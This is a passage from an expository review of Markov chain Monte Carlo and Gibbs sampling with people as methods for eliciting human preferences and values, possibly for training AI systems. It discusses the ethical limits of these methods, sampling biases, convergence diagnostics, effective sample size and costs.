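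Hsu and colleagues recommended their method to machine-learning researchers who want to train systems to categorise images and other complex material. A year later, Harrison and colleagues warned against much the same use of GSP. They wrote in their ethics statement that researchers should not confuse subjective judgements with objective truth. If participants put glasses on a face to make it look intelligent, this shows that they associate glasses with intelligence, not that people who wear glasses are more intelligent.

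They compare this mistake with physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces, and worry about amplifying stereotypes of race and gender. They say nobody should use GSP to produce training data for machine-learning algorithms, or to tune them, without making it absolutely clear that the purpose is to study human stereotypes.

Harrison and colleagues' paper was flagged as a possible ethical concern during peer review. One reviewer disagreed with the flag but still asked them to state more clearly that the method is for understanding biases, not for creating training data. Another reviewer thought readers could use the face results to reinforce racial and gender stereotypes, and wanted the main text to explain that the faces show what participants have in mind, not the character of people with similar faces.

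Taken literally, the rule would also forbid training an assistant on samples of the replies people like, but the reason for the rule is weaker in that case. If a developer wants to know which replies users enjoy, the users' subjective judgements are the right evidence, because there is no separate truth for them to get wrong.

The reason applies fully when the question names a quality that a reply can actually have or lack. A chain for "trustworthy" medical advice would collect replies that sound trustworthy, perhaps because they use a confident tone and technical terms. A developer who trained an assistant on these samples would teach it to sound trustworthy whether or not its advice was correct. Words such as "honest", "safe" and "accurate" would cause the same problem.

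### Are preferences the wrong target?

Even a chain that measured preferences perfectly might not measure values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the "preferentist" approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and tries to build AI systems that satisfy them. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from rich concepts such as kindness or cowardice. A utility doesn't represent those reasons or concepts.

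In the biopsy example, one person may choose the plain reply because it respects the patient's right to decide, and another because it is shorter. Both choices add weight to the same reply. But the two people would disagree about a long, frank reply, and the samples would not show this until the chain reached such a reply. A developer who needs to predict judgements about new situations would want to know each person's reasons.

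Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to the usual model of choice, the softmax formula that GSP relies on. It allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. For instance, they may prefer a reply that mentions a 90% chance of survival to one that mentions a 10% chance of death, although the two are equivalent. A chain would record that preference as a real difference in utility, and collecting more answers would not correct the error.

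Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A standard for medical assistants could prohibit misleading a patient about a diagnosis, even if most people would rather read a soothing reply. Samples of people's likings might be useful evidence about matters such as tone, but they couldn't replace the negotiation.

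Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, keep values as the target but define them differently. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and that is not merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want a place that is open and that allows an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes. An ordinary choice between two restaurants reflects both criteria, and so would a chain of such choices.

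The most recent objection concerns pairwise comparisons. Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that some of people's priorities concern a whole decision rule rather than any single case. For example, someone may want an assistant to be equally frank with rich and poor patients. A single reply can't be equal or unequal, so a chain that compares replies one pair at a time can't detect this priority, however long it runs. Flanigan and Si prove that the most extreme priorities of this kind can't be detected from such comparisons, even by an analyst who knows they might exist.

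Flanigan and Si also object to forcing people to choose. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will hit either a thousand strangers or the participant's mother. In another, it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A person might answer both at random, the first because two strong priorities conflict and the second because nothing is at stake. In each case, a chain would give the two items equal weights. Flanigan and Si suggest letting people report that they are undecided, and in their simulations this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences. A chain could also let people say they are undecided and toss a coin whenever they do, but this would pull the weights of the two items closer together.

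### Can a chain ask people to reflect?

A defender of the chains could reply that they aren't limited to likings. Researchers could ask participants which reply they would still defend to the patient a year later, or have them compare whole policies or values instead of individual replies. These changes would answer part of each objection, and some researchers already ask people for reflective comparisons, though not in chains.

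Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to three divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. The chatbot summarised what mattered to each person on a "values card". One card might be about helping someone make their own choice without imposing an agenda. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given context, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network they call a moral graph. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

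A chain could use the same cards and question, with one card as the current item and another as the proposal, and it would visit the wiser values more often. However, people might judge which card sounds wiser, which would bring back the typicality problem in a new form. The approval figures show that people were satisfied with the process, which matters for its legitimacy, but not that they would make the same judgements after another week of thought.

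Other research casts some doubt on that. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The 30 people in one study and 82 in another took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for the easy pairs, but only 86 to 88% of the time for the controversial ones. Participants in that study could go back before confirming a choice and rarely did, so accidental choices probably explain little of the inconsistency.

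A chain can tolerate some inconsistency because its choice rule assumes that choices are partly random. Under that rule, a person who picks one patient 86% of the time is treated as giving that patient about six times the weight of the other. But Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and found that the models made significantly different predictions, which suggests that people may change how they decide from one day to the next. That would be a bigger problem, because the distribution the chain is meant to sample from would keep changing.

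The order of the questions could make this worse. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that use a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. These methods assume that preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, but research in moral psychology suggests that this may be false for moral judgements. They also assume that the researcher has chosen the right kind of model and that the answers aren't too noisy. A chain has the advantage of needing no model of people's moral preferences, but its questions also depend on earlier answers. If seeing several harsh replies makes a merely blunt one seem kind, the next choice will reflect the sequence as well as the person's values.

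Reflection is supposed to change people's judgements, so a researcher who wants reflective answers can't require those answers to stay completely stable. One approach is to have people finish reflecting first. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had a language model discuss examples of an AI agent's behaviour with each participant. After the participant commented on the examples, the model guessed which features mattered to them, suggested others to consider, and asked about an example it was unsure of. A language model then used the whole conversation to predict the person's judgements.

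In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent that gathered apples was respectful of others. In a second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The system with a reflective discussion predicted people's judgments 9 to 12% more accurately than a similar system without one. This is encouraging, but the samples were small, and participants judged the 50 test cases after the discussion, so the predictions would also have become more accurate if the model's suggestions had changed what people cared about.

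Talking to a chatbot before the chains begin could change the values that participants express in them. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report such effects in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. A chain that began after such a conversation could settle quickly and pass every test of convergence, but the values it sampled might come partly from the chatbot. Researchers could check for this by randomly assigning people to different chatbots or human interviewers before the chains begin. If the chains still ended in the same place, it would be more plausible that the values were the participants' own.

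## What biases do the samples carry?

Even if all participants answer the intended question, the samples can misrepresent what they think. The theory assumes that people are equally consistent throughout, that their answers depend only on the items shown, that the space of items doesn't favour any particular kind, and that everyone contributing to a chain has the same subjective distribution. Real experiments violate all four assumptions to some degree. Other ways of collecting human judgements have similar weaknesses. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement, contested values and limited attention among the bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. In a chain, however, each answer also determines the next question, so an error can last longer or build up.

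### Consistency and attention

A large γ exaggerates the lead of people's favourites and a small one reduces it, which can create false differences between groups. Suppose older and younger people share the same weights for purple, blue and grey, those from the earlier lavender example, but γ is 2 for older people and 1 for younger people. Purple is then 78% of the older people's samples and 60% of the younger people's. A researcher might conclude that older people have a narrower idea of lavender, when they only answered more carefully.

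γ can also change during an experiment. If people get tired, their choices become less consistent and the samples spread out. Discarding the early trials as burn-in then makes the problem worse, because it removes the answers people gave while they were still fresh. Practice and rewards can have the opposite effect. In most of their experiments, Harrison and colleagues promised a bonus of up to a dollar for high-quality answers. They measured quality by repeating a few questions and checking whether people answered them the same way. This discourages random clicking, but the surest way to earn the full bonus is to always pick the favourite, which raises γ. Participants didn't know how the researchers measured quality, so the effect may have been small.

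Inattention can do more damage than a low γ. A person with a low γ is unreliable about close calls but still rejects most terrible items, while a person who isn't looking accepts half of them. Suppose a space contains one excellent item with a weight of 1,000 and 999 poor ones with a weight of 1 each. The excellent item should make up half of the samples. Now suppose people choose blindly on one trial in ten, and the program picks its proposals at random from the whole space. People then choose a poor item over the excellent one about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%. After they do, it takes about 1,000 proposals on average for the excellent item to come up again, so its share of the samples falls from 50% to less than 2%.

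Blind answers do much less damage with sliders. If the same 1,000 items lay along one slider, the next attentive person could move the handle straight back, and the excellent item would keep about 45% of the samples. This difference may be one reason why the two-way colour chains produced red grass and blue lemons. Keeping proposals close to the current item would also limit the damage, since a single blind choice couldn't take the chain far.

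Removing careless answers afterwards is difficult when several people share a chain. If one person completes a whole chain, the researcher can discard it. Harrison and colleagues point out that discarding answers isn't practical once other people have built on them, so in shared chains they kept the answers of people who dropped out partway.

### Traces of earlier trials

In a chain of two-way choices, the current item can appear on many trials in a row. If one person does all the trials, they may recognise it and either stick with it or get bored. Sticking with it on a fixed share of trials, whatever the proposal, slows the chain but doesn't change how often each item appears in the long run, because every item stays proportionally longer. A preference for new items lets poor ones in more easily. Sanborn and colleagues simulated a simple bias of this kind for a distribution with two peaks,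 and the peaks stayed roughly where they should be but became wider.

This does little harm if the aim is to find a typical giraffe. It is a bigger problem if earlier items change what the person thinks a giraffe looks like, as may have happened in the pilot study with fish. Chains that drift together can still pass the usual test of convergence. Sanborn and colleagues suggest mixing in chains from other categories, so that people don't see a long run of similar items.

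Sliders raise the further question of where the handle starts. Harrison and colleagues randomised each slider's direction, so that moving right increased the value about half the time. This cancels out a habit of moving right, but not a habit of leaving the handle where it is. The effect of that habit depends on the starting position:

| Where the handle starts | Effect of people who don't move it |
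|---|---|
| At the current value | The chain slows down, but its long-run shares stay the same |
| In the middle of the slider | Too many samples have middle values |
| At a random position | The samples spread out along the slider |

The first row, where the handle starts at the current value, is only true if everyone is equally likely to leave the handle alone. Suppose a slider has two positions, for replies with and without jokes. Half of the people always choose no jokes, and the others don't care. If the people who don't care pick a position at random, 75% of the samples have no jokes, which reflects the average preference. But if they leave the handle alone, they pass on the previous answer, so once someone who objects to jokes has taken a turn, every later sample has no jokes. The same would happen if only one person in ten objected to jokes, though it would take longer.

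### Too many items of one kind

A chain can also favour items that are more common in the space. Suppose 90 of every 100 slider settings produce a man's face and the rest a woman's, and people find all the faces equally trustworthy. About 90% of the samples for "trustworthy" will then be men's faces, although no participant preferred them.

Harrison and colleagues looked for biases of this kind in their face experiment. They asked 286 people to describe 1,008 faces, including photographs used to train StyleGAN, faces it generated at random, and faces from the chains. Each set had fairly equal numbers of men and women, but the men in the photographs looked older than the women, and StyleGAN widened this gap. Men were also more likely to wear glasses and formal clothes, while women were more likely to smile.

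Among the faces from the chains, glasses and formal clothes went with "intelligent", and smiles went with "attractive" and "fun". A participant who moved a slider to add glasses to an "intelligent" face might also have made it more masculine without meaning to. The samples can't show whether participants associate intelligence with men or only with glasses. Harrison and colleagues offer the slider effect as a hypothesis that fits the data, but they didn't test each step separately.

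Written options have the same problem. If a list has five versions of "ask your doctor" and one plain answer to the patient's question, and people like all six equally, advice to ask a doctor makes up five sixths of the samples. Anyone who can add rewordings to the list can increase the apparent support for a view. The list of moral words in the previous section had 32 words for each type of concern, which avoids the crudest form of this problem.

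Researchers can check for bias from the generator by running the same program with random answers instead of people's. If the random chains contain 90% men and the human chains do too, the participants showed no gender preference. Dividing each share in the human chains by its share in the random chains corrects for the generator's bias. The random run needs no participants, but somebody still has to classify the items. The correction also can't add faces or replies that the generator never produces.

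### A reply that neither group likes

Disagreement between people causes errors even if everyone is attentive and the space is balanced. For example, half of the people might strongly prefer the plain reply to the biopsy report from the previous section, and half might strongly prefer the soothing one, while neither group likes the cautious one.

| | Plain | Cautious | Soothing |
|---|---|---|---|
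| Weights of people who prefer plain | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weights of people who prefer soothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two groups | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Samples from an across-person MCMCP chain | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Bradley–Terry fit to everyone's choices | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The cautious reply gets almost twice the share it should. When people choose between plain and cautious, those who prefer plain pick it 0.8/0.9 of the time, or 89%. Those who prefer soothing dislike both options equally and pick plain 50% of the time. Overall, plain wins 69.4% of these choices. The flows between the two replies cancel when

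(share of plain) × 0.306 = (share of cautious) × 0.694,

so the plain reply gets 2.27 times the share of the cautious one. The same calculation applies to the soothing reply, and shares in the ratio 2.27 to 1 to 2.27 come to 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41.

The error arises because a coin toss between two disliked replies counts as much as a firm choice. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled choices gets the same error, because weights in the same ratio fit those choices perfectly. More consistent answers don't remove the error. If everyone always picked their favourite when it was on the screen and tossed a coin when it wasn't, nobody would pick the cautious reply over their favourite, but it would still get one seventh of the samples.

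Harrison and colleagues point out that a person who answers only once in a chain can't carry their peculiarities from one step to the next. This keeps the steps independent of each other, but as the example shows, independence doesn't guarantee that the samples match the average of people's distributions.

### Combinations that nobody wants

Slider chains can also go wrong when people want different combinations of features. Suppose the reply to the biopsy report may or may not include survival figures, and may use medical terms or everyday words. Half of the people want both figures and medical terms, and the other half want neither. Each person sets a slider to suit their own taste, regardless of how the other feature is set.

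A chain starts with neither feature. The first slider adds survival figures if the participant wants both features, which happens half the time. A new person then sets the slider for medical terms and adds them half the time, whether or not the reply has figures. After just one round, the chain is equally likely to be at any of the four combinations:

| | Medical terms | Everyday words |
|---|---|---|
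| Survival figures | 25%, wanted by half of the people | 25%, wanted by nobody |
| No survival figures | 25%, wanted by nobody | 25%, wanted by half of the people |

The chain stays this way however long it runs, so half of its samples are replies that nobody would have written. The chain itself produces these moderate replies, so they are not evidence for a compromise. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a single moderate answer can hide several clusters of judgements based on incompatible values. Two-way choices also fail to separate the replies people would write from the ones nobody would. If people pick whichever reply is closer to their ideal, every pair of combinations splits evenly, and a Bradley–Terry model gives all four the same score.

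The problem doesn't show up in averages either. Each feature is present in half of these samples, as it would be if half of them had both features and half had neither. Shared chains in the emotional speech experiment may therefore still have produced such mixtures, even though their average features were similar to those of single-person chains. The similar ratings are better evidence against mixtures, because a mixture of two people's ideas of anger should sound less convincing.

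One solution is to let each person set all the sliders before the next person takes over, and to record only the result of each full turn. In this example, every recorded reply would then have both features or neither. But with ten dimensions, each person would have to give ten answers per turn and would see ten closely related items in a row.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose people choose the plain reply over the soothing one because it is more honest, the soothing reply over the cautious one because it is warmer, and the cautious reply over the plain one because it is less frightening, each 80% of the time. Then no reply is the overall favourite.

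At each step, the program proposes one of the two other replies, each with probability ½. From the plain reply, the chain moves to the cautious one with probability ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 and to the soothing one with probability ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. The pattern is the same from the other replies, so the chain spends a third of its time at each. The samples look like those from people who consider all three replies equally good. A Bradley–Terry model also gives the replies equal scores, so it predicts an even split for choices that split 80 to 20.

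The difference is in the direction of the chain's moves. In 1,000 steps, the chain changes reply about 500 times. About 400 of these moves follow the order plain, cautious, soothing and back to plain, and only 100 go the other way. If the replies were equally good, there would be about 250 moves in each direction. Detailed balance requires the chain to move between any two replies equally often in both directions, on average, so an imbalance like this is a sign that no set of weights can explain the choices. Researchers can check for it without collecting more data if they keep the whole sequence, including the rejected proposals.

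This works well for three replies, but not for the sleep study's 215 million possible accounts, because a chain would almost never repeat a pair. The researcher would have to pick a few sets of three items and ask about every pair within each set.

Disagreement between people can also produce a circle, but a weaker one. A person who ranks the three replies in a fixed order can agree with at most two of the three majority choices, so if everyone has a fixed order, the three majorities can't average more than 67%. Majorities of 80% mean that some people don't have a fixed order, perhaps because each pair makes them think about a different quality. Separating people into groups wouldn't remove this problem.

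### When confident people dominate

In memory and learning chains, people adjust what they receive instead of making a new choice. This makes disagreement between participants more harmful, because people with strong expectations change what they receive more. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) simulated learners who each heard ten sentences in an invented language and then produced ten for the next learner. A grammatical rule applied to some of the sentences.

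Half of the learners weakly expected most sentences to follow the rule, as if they had already heard three sentences and two had followed it. The others strongly expected few to follow it, as if they had already heard eleven sentences and only one had followed it. If five of the ten new sentences follow the rule, a learner with the weak expectation estimates its frequency at (2 + 5)/(3 + 10), or 54%. A learner with the strong expectation estimates (1 + 5)/(11 + 10), or 29%, which is much further from the 50% they both heard.

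Chains of only weak learners settled at following the rule 67% of the time, and chains of only strong learners at 9%, as the proof for learners with the same prior predicts. The mixed chain settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two. Its weak learners followed the rule 36% of the time, far below their own expectation of 67%, while its strong learners rose only from 9% to 17.5%.

A small minority can have an even larger effect. In another simulation, 95% of the learners had no leaning and 5% were almost certain that the rule applied. The learners' average expectation was about 52%, but nearly 80% of the sentences ended up following the rule. When the learners always chose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one, almost everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth learner.

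Confident people don't always shift the average. Navarro and colleagues also simulated six populations whose beliefs varied continuously. In all six, the chains made people look more alike than they were, but the average clearly moved in only one, where the most extreme people were also the most confident and were mostly on the same side. If both sides have equally confident extremists, the average can stay accurate even though the spread is too narrow.

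Navarro and colleagues then tested the effect with real answers. Before the 2016 Australian election, they asked 196 Americans and 124 students in Australia who would win. The options were the two main party leaders, Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, and two retired prime ministers, John Howard of Australia and Gordon Brown of Britain. Participants first received a recommendation from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics closely but had been drinking. Most of the Americans (60%) followed the advice, while the students in Australia mostly chose Turnbull whatever the friend recommended.

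The researchers linked these answers into simulated chains, in which each answer became the next person's advice. Turnbull became the most common answer when as few as 10 to 20% of the people in a chain were Australian. In a chain that was 90% Australian, the Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time, while other Americans who estimated the chances directly gave him only 28%. A chain of only Americans also differed from the direct estimates, giving Brown 42% instead of 23%. Such a difference could arise if people picked the most probable answer instead of sampling, but it could also be due to chance, since the chains reused a limited number of answers.

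The Americans sensibly relied on people who knew more about the subject. With values, however, a person may be confident because they have thought carefully or because they refuse to listen, and a chain gives both kinds of people extra influence. Two-way choices avoid this problem as long as people can't tell which item is current. An undecided person then chooses at random instead of passing on the previous answer, and with only two options the long-run shares equal the average of everyone's weights. But a person who leaves a slider handle where it is passes on the previous answer, as the Americans did.

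Chains of teaching can make rules stricter than they were at the start. In one experiment from *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants imagined living on an island and teaching a newcomer about it. As the lessons passed from person to person, they shifted from descriptions to instructions, and participants became more likely to judge behaviour as forbidden and deserving of punishment. A developer who collected the final answers would get stricter values than the first participants expressed.

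Chains can also amplify small accidents. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes chains that began with two plural endings, mixed in the same proportion for every noun. The first learners happened to use one ending slightly more often with some nouns, and later learners exaggerated this until the noun fully determined the ending. Learning from several people at each step might prevent this, since those people would be less likely to share the same accidental preference.

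### Keeping people apart

The most direct remedy for disagreement is to have each person complete their own chains. In the example with three replies, half of the chains would then give 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, half would give 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and averaging them would give the correct 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. Harrison and colleagues suggest this kind of averaging to estimate a whole group's preferences. But every person then has to answer enough questions for a chain to settle, which brings back the problems of fatigue and memory of earlier trials, and each person also has their own unknown γ.

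Separate chains for each group need fewer answers per person. Harrison and colleagues did this for men and women in the dating experiment. They also ran face chains with participants from several countries, about half of them from India, and compared these with chains by Americans. All three American chains for "intelligent" ended with a white man, while the final faces from the three international chains included a woman and a man who wasn't white. Harrison and colleagues warn that much of this difference could be chance, and three chains per group are far too few to tell.

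If several people contribute to each chain, the researcher has to choose the groups in advance and run separate chains for each one. Splitting people by country won't help if the disagreement is between doctors and patients. If each chain comes from one person, the researcher can regroup the chains later. Either way, somebody has to decide how much weight each group should get when the groups want different things, because the samples don't determine those weights.

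It also helps to use the same widely spaced starting items for every group and every question. Differences between groups then can't come from different starting points, and if the chains don't meet, researchers can tell that they haven't settled. However, each additional chain needs its own burn-in, and this method won't detect an error that affects all the chains equally, such as a generator that adds glasses mostly to men.

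### Asking the same question twice

If exactly half of the participants choose the plain reply over the soothing one, either everyone is unsure or there are two firm camps. Repeating the question can tell these apart. A person who picks the plain reply with probability P gives the same answer twice with probability

P² + (1 − P)².

If everyone is unsure, P is 0.5 and people repeat their answer only half the time. With two firm camps, almost everyone repeats it.

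Repeated questions can also reveal inattention, if people contradict themselves on easy pairs, and changes in γ, if people become less consistent towards the end. But repeated questions alone can't measure γ, because a larger γ and larger differences in utility increase consistency in exactly the same way. To estimate γ, the researcher needs items with known weights, such as the fish that people learned about in training, and has to assume that people are equally consistent about fish and the items of interest.

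Each repeated question takes time and doesn't add a step to the chain. Harrison and colleagues repeated four to eight questions per person. With eight repeats and a true agreement rate of 76%, the measured rate for one person would typically be off by about 15 percentage points. This many repeats per person is enough to estimate the average consistency of a large group, but not to correct each person's samples.

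### Cognitive tomography

Researchers can model how people make errors and infer a subjective distribution from their answers, instead of assuming that people choose by Barker's rule and treating their choices as samples. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) developed one such method in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*. Ten people did two tasks with faces that varied along two dimensions of shape. In one they chose the more familiar of two faces, and in the other they picked the odd one out of three.

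For each task, Houlsby and colleagues wrote down an *observer model*, which gives the probability of each answer if the person has subjective distribution D and a certain amount of noise and bias, written Ω. The noise affects both what the person sees and how they decide. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible distribution after all the answers:

p(D | answers) ∝ p(D) × ∫ p(answers | D, Ω) p(Ω) dΩ.

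The integral averages over all plausible amounts of noise and bias, so the researchers don't have to assume a particular amount of either. A chain's recorded choices could serve as data, but the questions don't have to come from a chain.

The distributions often had more than one peak and differed greatly between people. But one person's distributions from the two tasks were significantly more alike than different people's distributions from the same task. This is good evidence that the method measured something about each person and not just how they approached one task. People differed a lot even about which faces seem familiar, which counts against the assumption that everyone on a shared chain has the same subjective distribution.

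When Houlsby and colleagues repeated some questions, people gave the same answer 76% of the time in the familiarity task and 62% in the odd-one-out task. Random guessing would give 50% and 33%. More consistent people had more similar distributions in the two tasks (r = 0.69), which suggests that some of the differences between tasks were noise. With only ten people, though, that correlation is very uncertain.

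The distributions also predicted people's answers to new questions. Distributions from the familiarity task predicted the odd-one-out answers about as well as those from the odd-one-out task. When the researchers replaced each distribution with a single bell curve with the same average and spread, the predictions got significantly worse, so the additional peaks were probably real. Most of the MCMCP and GSP experiments lack such a test, because they only checked whether other people liked the samples.

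An observer model can include slips of attention, a preference for the item on the left, or a tendency to leave the slider alone. But if γ and the utilities affect the answers only through their product, researchers can separate them only by relying on starting assumptions or adding a second task that depends on noise in a different way. A wrong observer model leads to the wrong distribution. When Houlsby and colleagues assumed that people simply picked the most or least familiar face as the odd one out, the predictions were much worse and sometimes close to chance. They could detect this mistake because the faces varied in only two dimensions and people had done two different tasks. With seventeen attributes, as in the sleep study, researchers would need many more answers or much stronger assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

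## How many judgements does a chain need, and how far does it scale?

Separate chains for each person, repeated questions and extra starting points all reduce bias, but they require more answers. A chain also provides less information than the same number of independent answers, because researchers discard the early answers and each remaining one resembles those next to it.

### What a correlated answer is worth

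If a lavender chain is at a bluish purple, the next sample will probably be a bluish purple too. Either the participant rejected the proposal, which repeats the same colour, or the proposal was only slightly different. Let ρₖ be the correlation between samples that are k steps apart. Once a chain has settled, the average of n samples has a variance of about

(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …),

where σ² is the variance of a single sample. Each correlation counts twice because a sample resembles both the ones before it and the ones after it. With independent samples the variance would be σ²/n, so the chain's average is as reliable as the average of

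n / (1 + 2Σρₖ)

independent samples. Statisticians call this number the *effective sample size*.

Suppose the correlation between samples k steps apart is 0.9ᵏ. The sum 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … is 9, so the divisor is 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, and a chain of 1,200 answers gives about as much information as 63 independent samples. If 10% of the samples express a minority's view, the standard error of that share is 3.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,200 independent samples. The true share could easily be 5% or 15%, even before considering the unknown γ. Keeping only every twentieth sample would make the remaining ones nearly independent but wouldn't add information.

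Real chains can do worse than this. León-Villagrá, Otsubo and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Category Representations with Linked MCMC with people*, repeated the experiment with apples, oranges and grapes. Eight people each made 6,003 choices, split between nine chains of 667. The effective sample size, averaged over the six numbers that describe a fruit, was about 11 per chain, or one independent sample for every 60 choices. This is roughly what one would expect if the correlation fell as 0.97ᵏ. Each person spent about three hours on the task.

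### Checking that the chains have settled

A chain that is stuck near red apples can look just as stable as one that has explored every kind of apple. Researchers therefore run several chains from different starting points and check whether they agree. A common statistic for this, the *potential scale reduction factor*, compares the differences between chains with the variation within them. For long chains it is approximately

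√((W + B) / W),

where W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chains' averages. Suppose two lavender chains have average hues of 260 and 280, and the hues within each chain have a standard deviation of 10. Then W is 100, B is 200 and the statistic is 1.73, so the chains clearly disagree. If the averages were 269 and 271, it would be 1.01. A common rule of thumb is to keep going until the value falls below 1.1.

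León-Villagrá and colleagues used a version of this statistic that covers several dimensions at once. It averaged 1.89 for the eight people who worked alone, so by the usual standard many of their chains had not settled after three hours. Even a low value doesn't prove convergence, because every chain may have missed the same kind of apple.

### Waiting for the previous answer

A developer who wants 10,000 separate comparisons can send them all out at once. In a chain, nobody can answer question 500 until somebody has answered question 499. Running more chains in parallel saves time, but each has its own burn-in. The table shows the trade-off for 10,000 two-way choices if each takes 3.3 seconds and each chain needs a burn-in of 100:

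| Number of chains | Choices per chain | Choices left after burn-in | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9.2 hours |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 55 minutes |
| 50 | 200 | 5,000 | 11 minutes |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 5.5 minutes |

These times assume that someone is always ready to answer. But a participant may start a question and then close the browser, which blocks the chain for everyone else. Harrison and colleagues cancelled such questions after 60 seconds and gave them to someone else. Their image generator was also slow, so they prepared the faces in advance.

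Quality checks can add to the delay. Checking answers before they enter a shared chain avoids having to remove careless ones after other people have built on them. In their study of happy and sad faces, Hsu and colleagues did this by mixing in 40 questions with obvious answers. They added a participant's choices to the chain only if the participant got at least 27 right. But this means the next person has to wait for a whole session to finish, so a chain of ten 25-minute sessions takes at least four hours.

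### Answers, hours and dollars

The published experiments vary widely in size:

| Experiment | Calculation | Total answers | Answers per word or category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, two-way choices or sliders | 8 words × 5 chains × 30 steps | 1,200 | 150 |
| Colours, ten answers per step | 1,200 × 10 | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| Faces, five answers per step | 6 words × 3 chains × 50 steps × 5 | 4,500 | 750 |
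| Stick-figure animals | 8 people × 4 animals × 999 choices | 31,968 | 7,992 |
| Fruit, each person working alone | 8 people × 3 fruits × 2,001 choices | 48,024 | 16,008 |

The first three experiments were meant mainly to find good examples, while the last two were meant to map whole distributions, which explains much of the difference in their size.

The answers cost little to collect. Hsu and colleagues' participants made about one choice every 3.3 seconds. At that pace, the 1,200 two-way colour choices would take 66 minutes, which would cost about $10 at Harrison and colleagues' rate of $9 an hour. Setting a slider takes longer, but even at ten seconds each, 1,200 answers would cost only $30. Other expenses can easily be larger. Harrison and colleagues also paid for screening tests, and their bonuses of up to a dollar each could have added $57 for the 57 people who made the two-way choices.

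Text would cost much more because people have to read it. Suppose it takes a minute to compare two long replies to the biopsy report from the earlier example. If the chain needed 60 choices per independent sample, as in the fruit experiment, each sample would cost $9 and a hundred would cost $900. If correlations fell as 0.9ᵏ instead, a hundred would cost $285. Both figures cover only one user's question and exclude burn-in, and doctors would charge far more than $9 an hour.

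### Sharing the work between people

Choosing between fruits for three hours is tedious, so León-Villagrá and colleagues also tested *linked* chains, in which each person works for 15 minutes and the next person continues from where they stopped. It took about 15 people to make as many choices as one person working alone, and 123 to match all eight people who worked alone.

The linked chains agreed with each other better, with an average scale reduction factor of 1.34, compared with 1.89 for the other chains, possibly because a new person may accept a proposal that the previous person would have kept rejecting. The effective sample sizes were about the same. Another 40 people rated how much fruits from both kinds of chain resembled apples, oranges and grapes, and the ratings hardly differed between the two kinds.

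Linking made each session shorter, but it didn't save money. The linked participants spent about 31 hours in total, compared with 24 for the people who worked alone. They also received $5 for 15 minutes instead of $10 an hour, so their payments came to $615 instead of about $240.

Linking may also reduce the variety of the samples. People who worked alone produced both round and oblong grapes, while the linked chains produced mostly round ones. With so few independent samples this may be chance, but it could also happen if some people think of oblong grapes and others keep changing them back. León-Villagrá and colleagues warn that linked chains hide individual differences. They recommend linking for people who can't sit through long sessions, such as young children. *Charting children's fruit categories with Markov-Chain Monte Carlo with People* (León-Villagrá, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023)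 later used MCMCP with children.

### Letting a classifier make the proposals

A chain can also need fewer judgements if participants aren't asked about candidates they will almost certainly reject. If a participant has to pick the sadder of two faces and one is beaming, the researcher learns almost nothing from the answer. *PriorProbe* (Yan, Chater and Sanborn, 2026) used a "gatekeeper", a neural network trained to recognise facial expressions. When the question is about sadness, the network mostly proposes faces that it classifies as sad, whichever face the chain is currently on.

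These proposals aren't symmetric, because the gatekeeper proposes some faces more often than others. If p(x) is the person's weight for face x and g(x) is the probability that the gatekeeper proposes it, the flow from x to y is

π(x) × g(y) × p(y) / (p(x) + p(y)).

The flow from y back to x has the same formula with x and y swapped. The two flows are equal when π(x) is proportional to p(x) × g(x), so the samples reflect both the person's judgements and the gatekeeper's. To recover the person's weights, the researcher counts each sample in proportion to 1/g(x).

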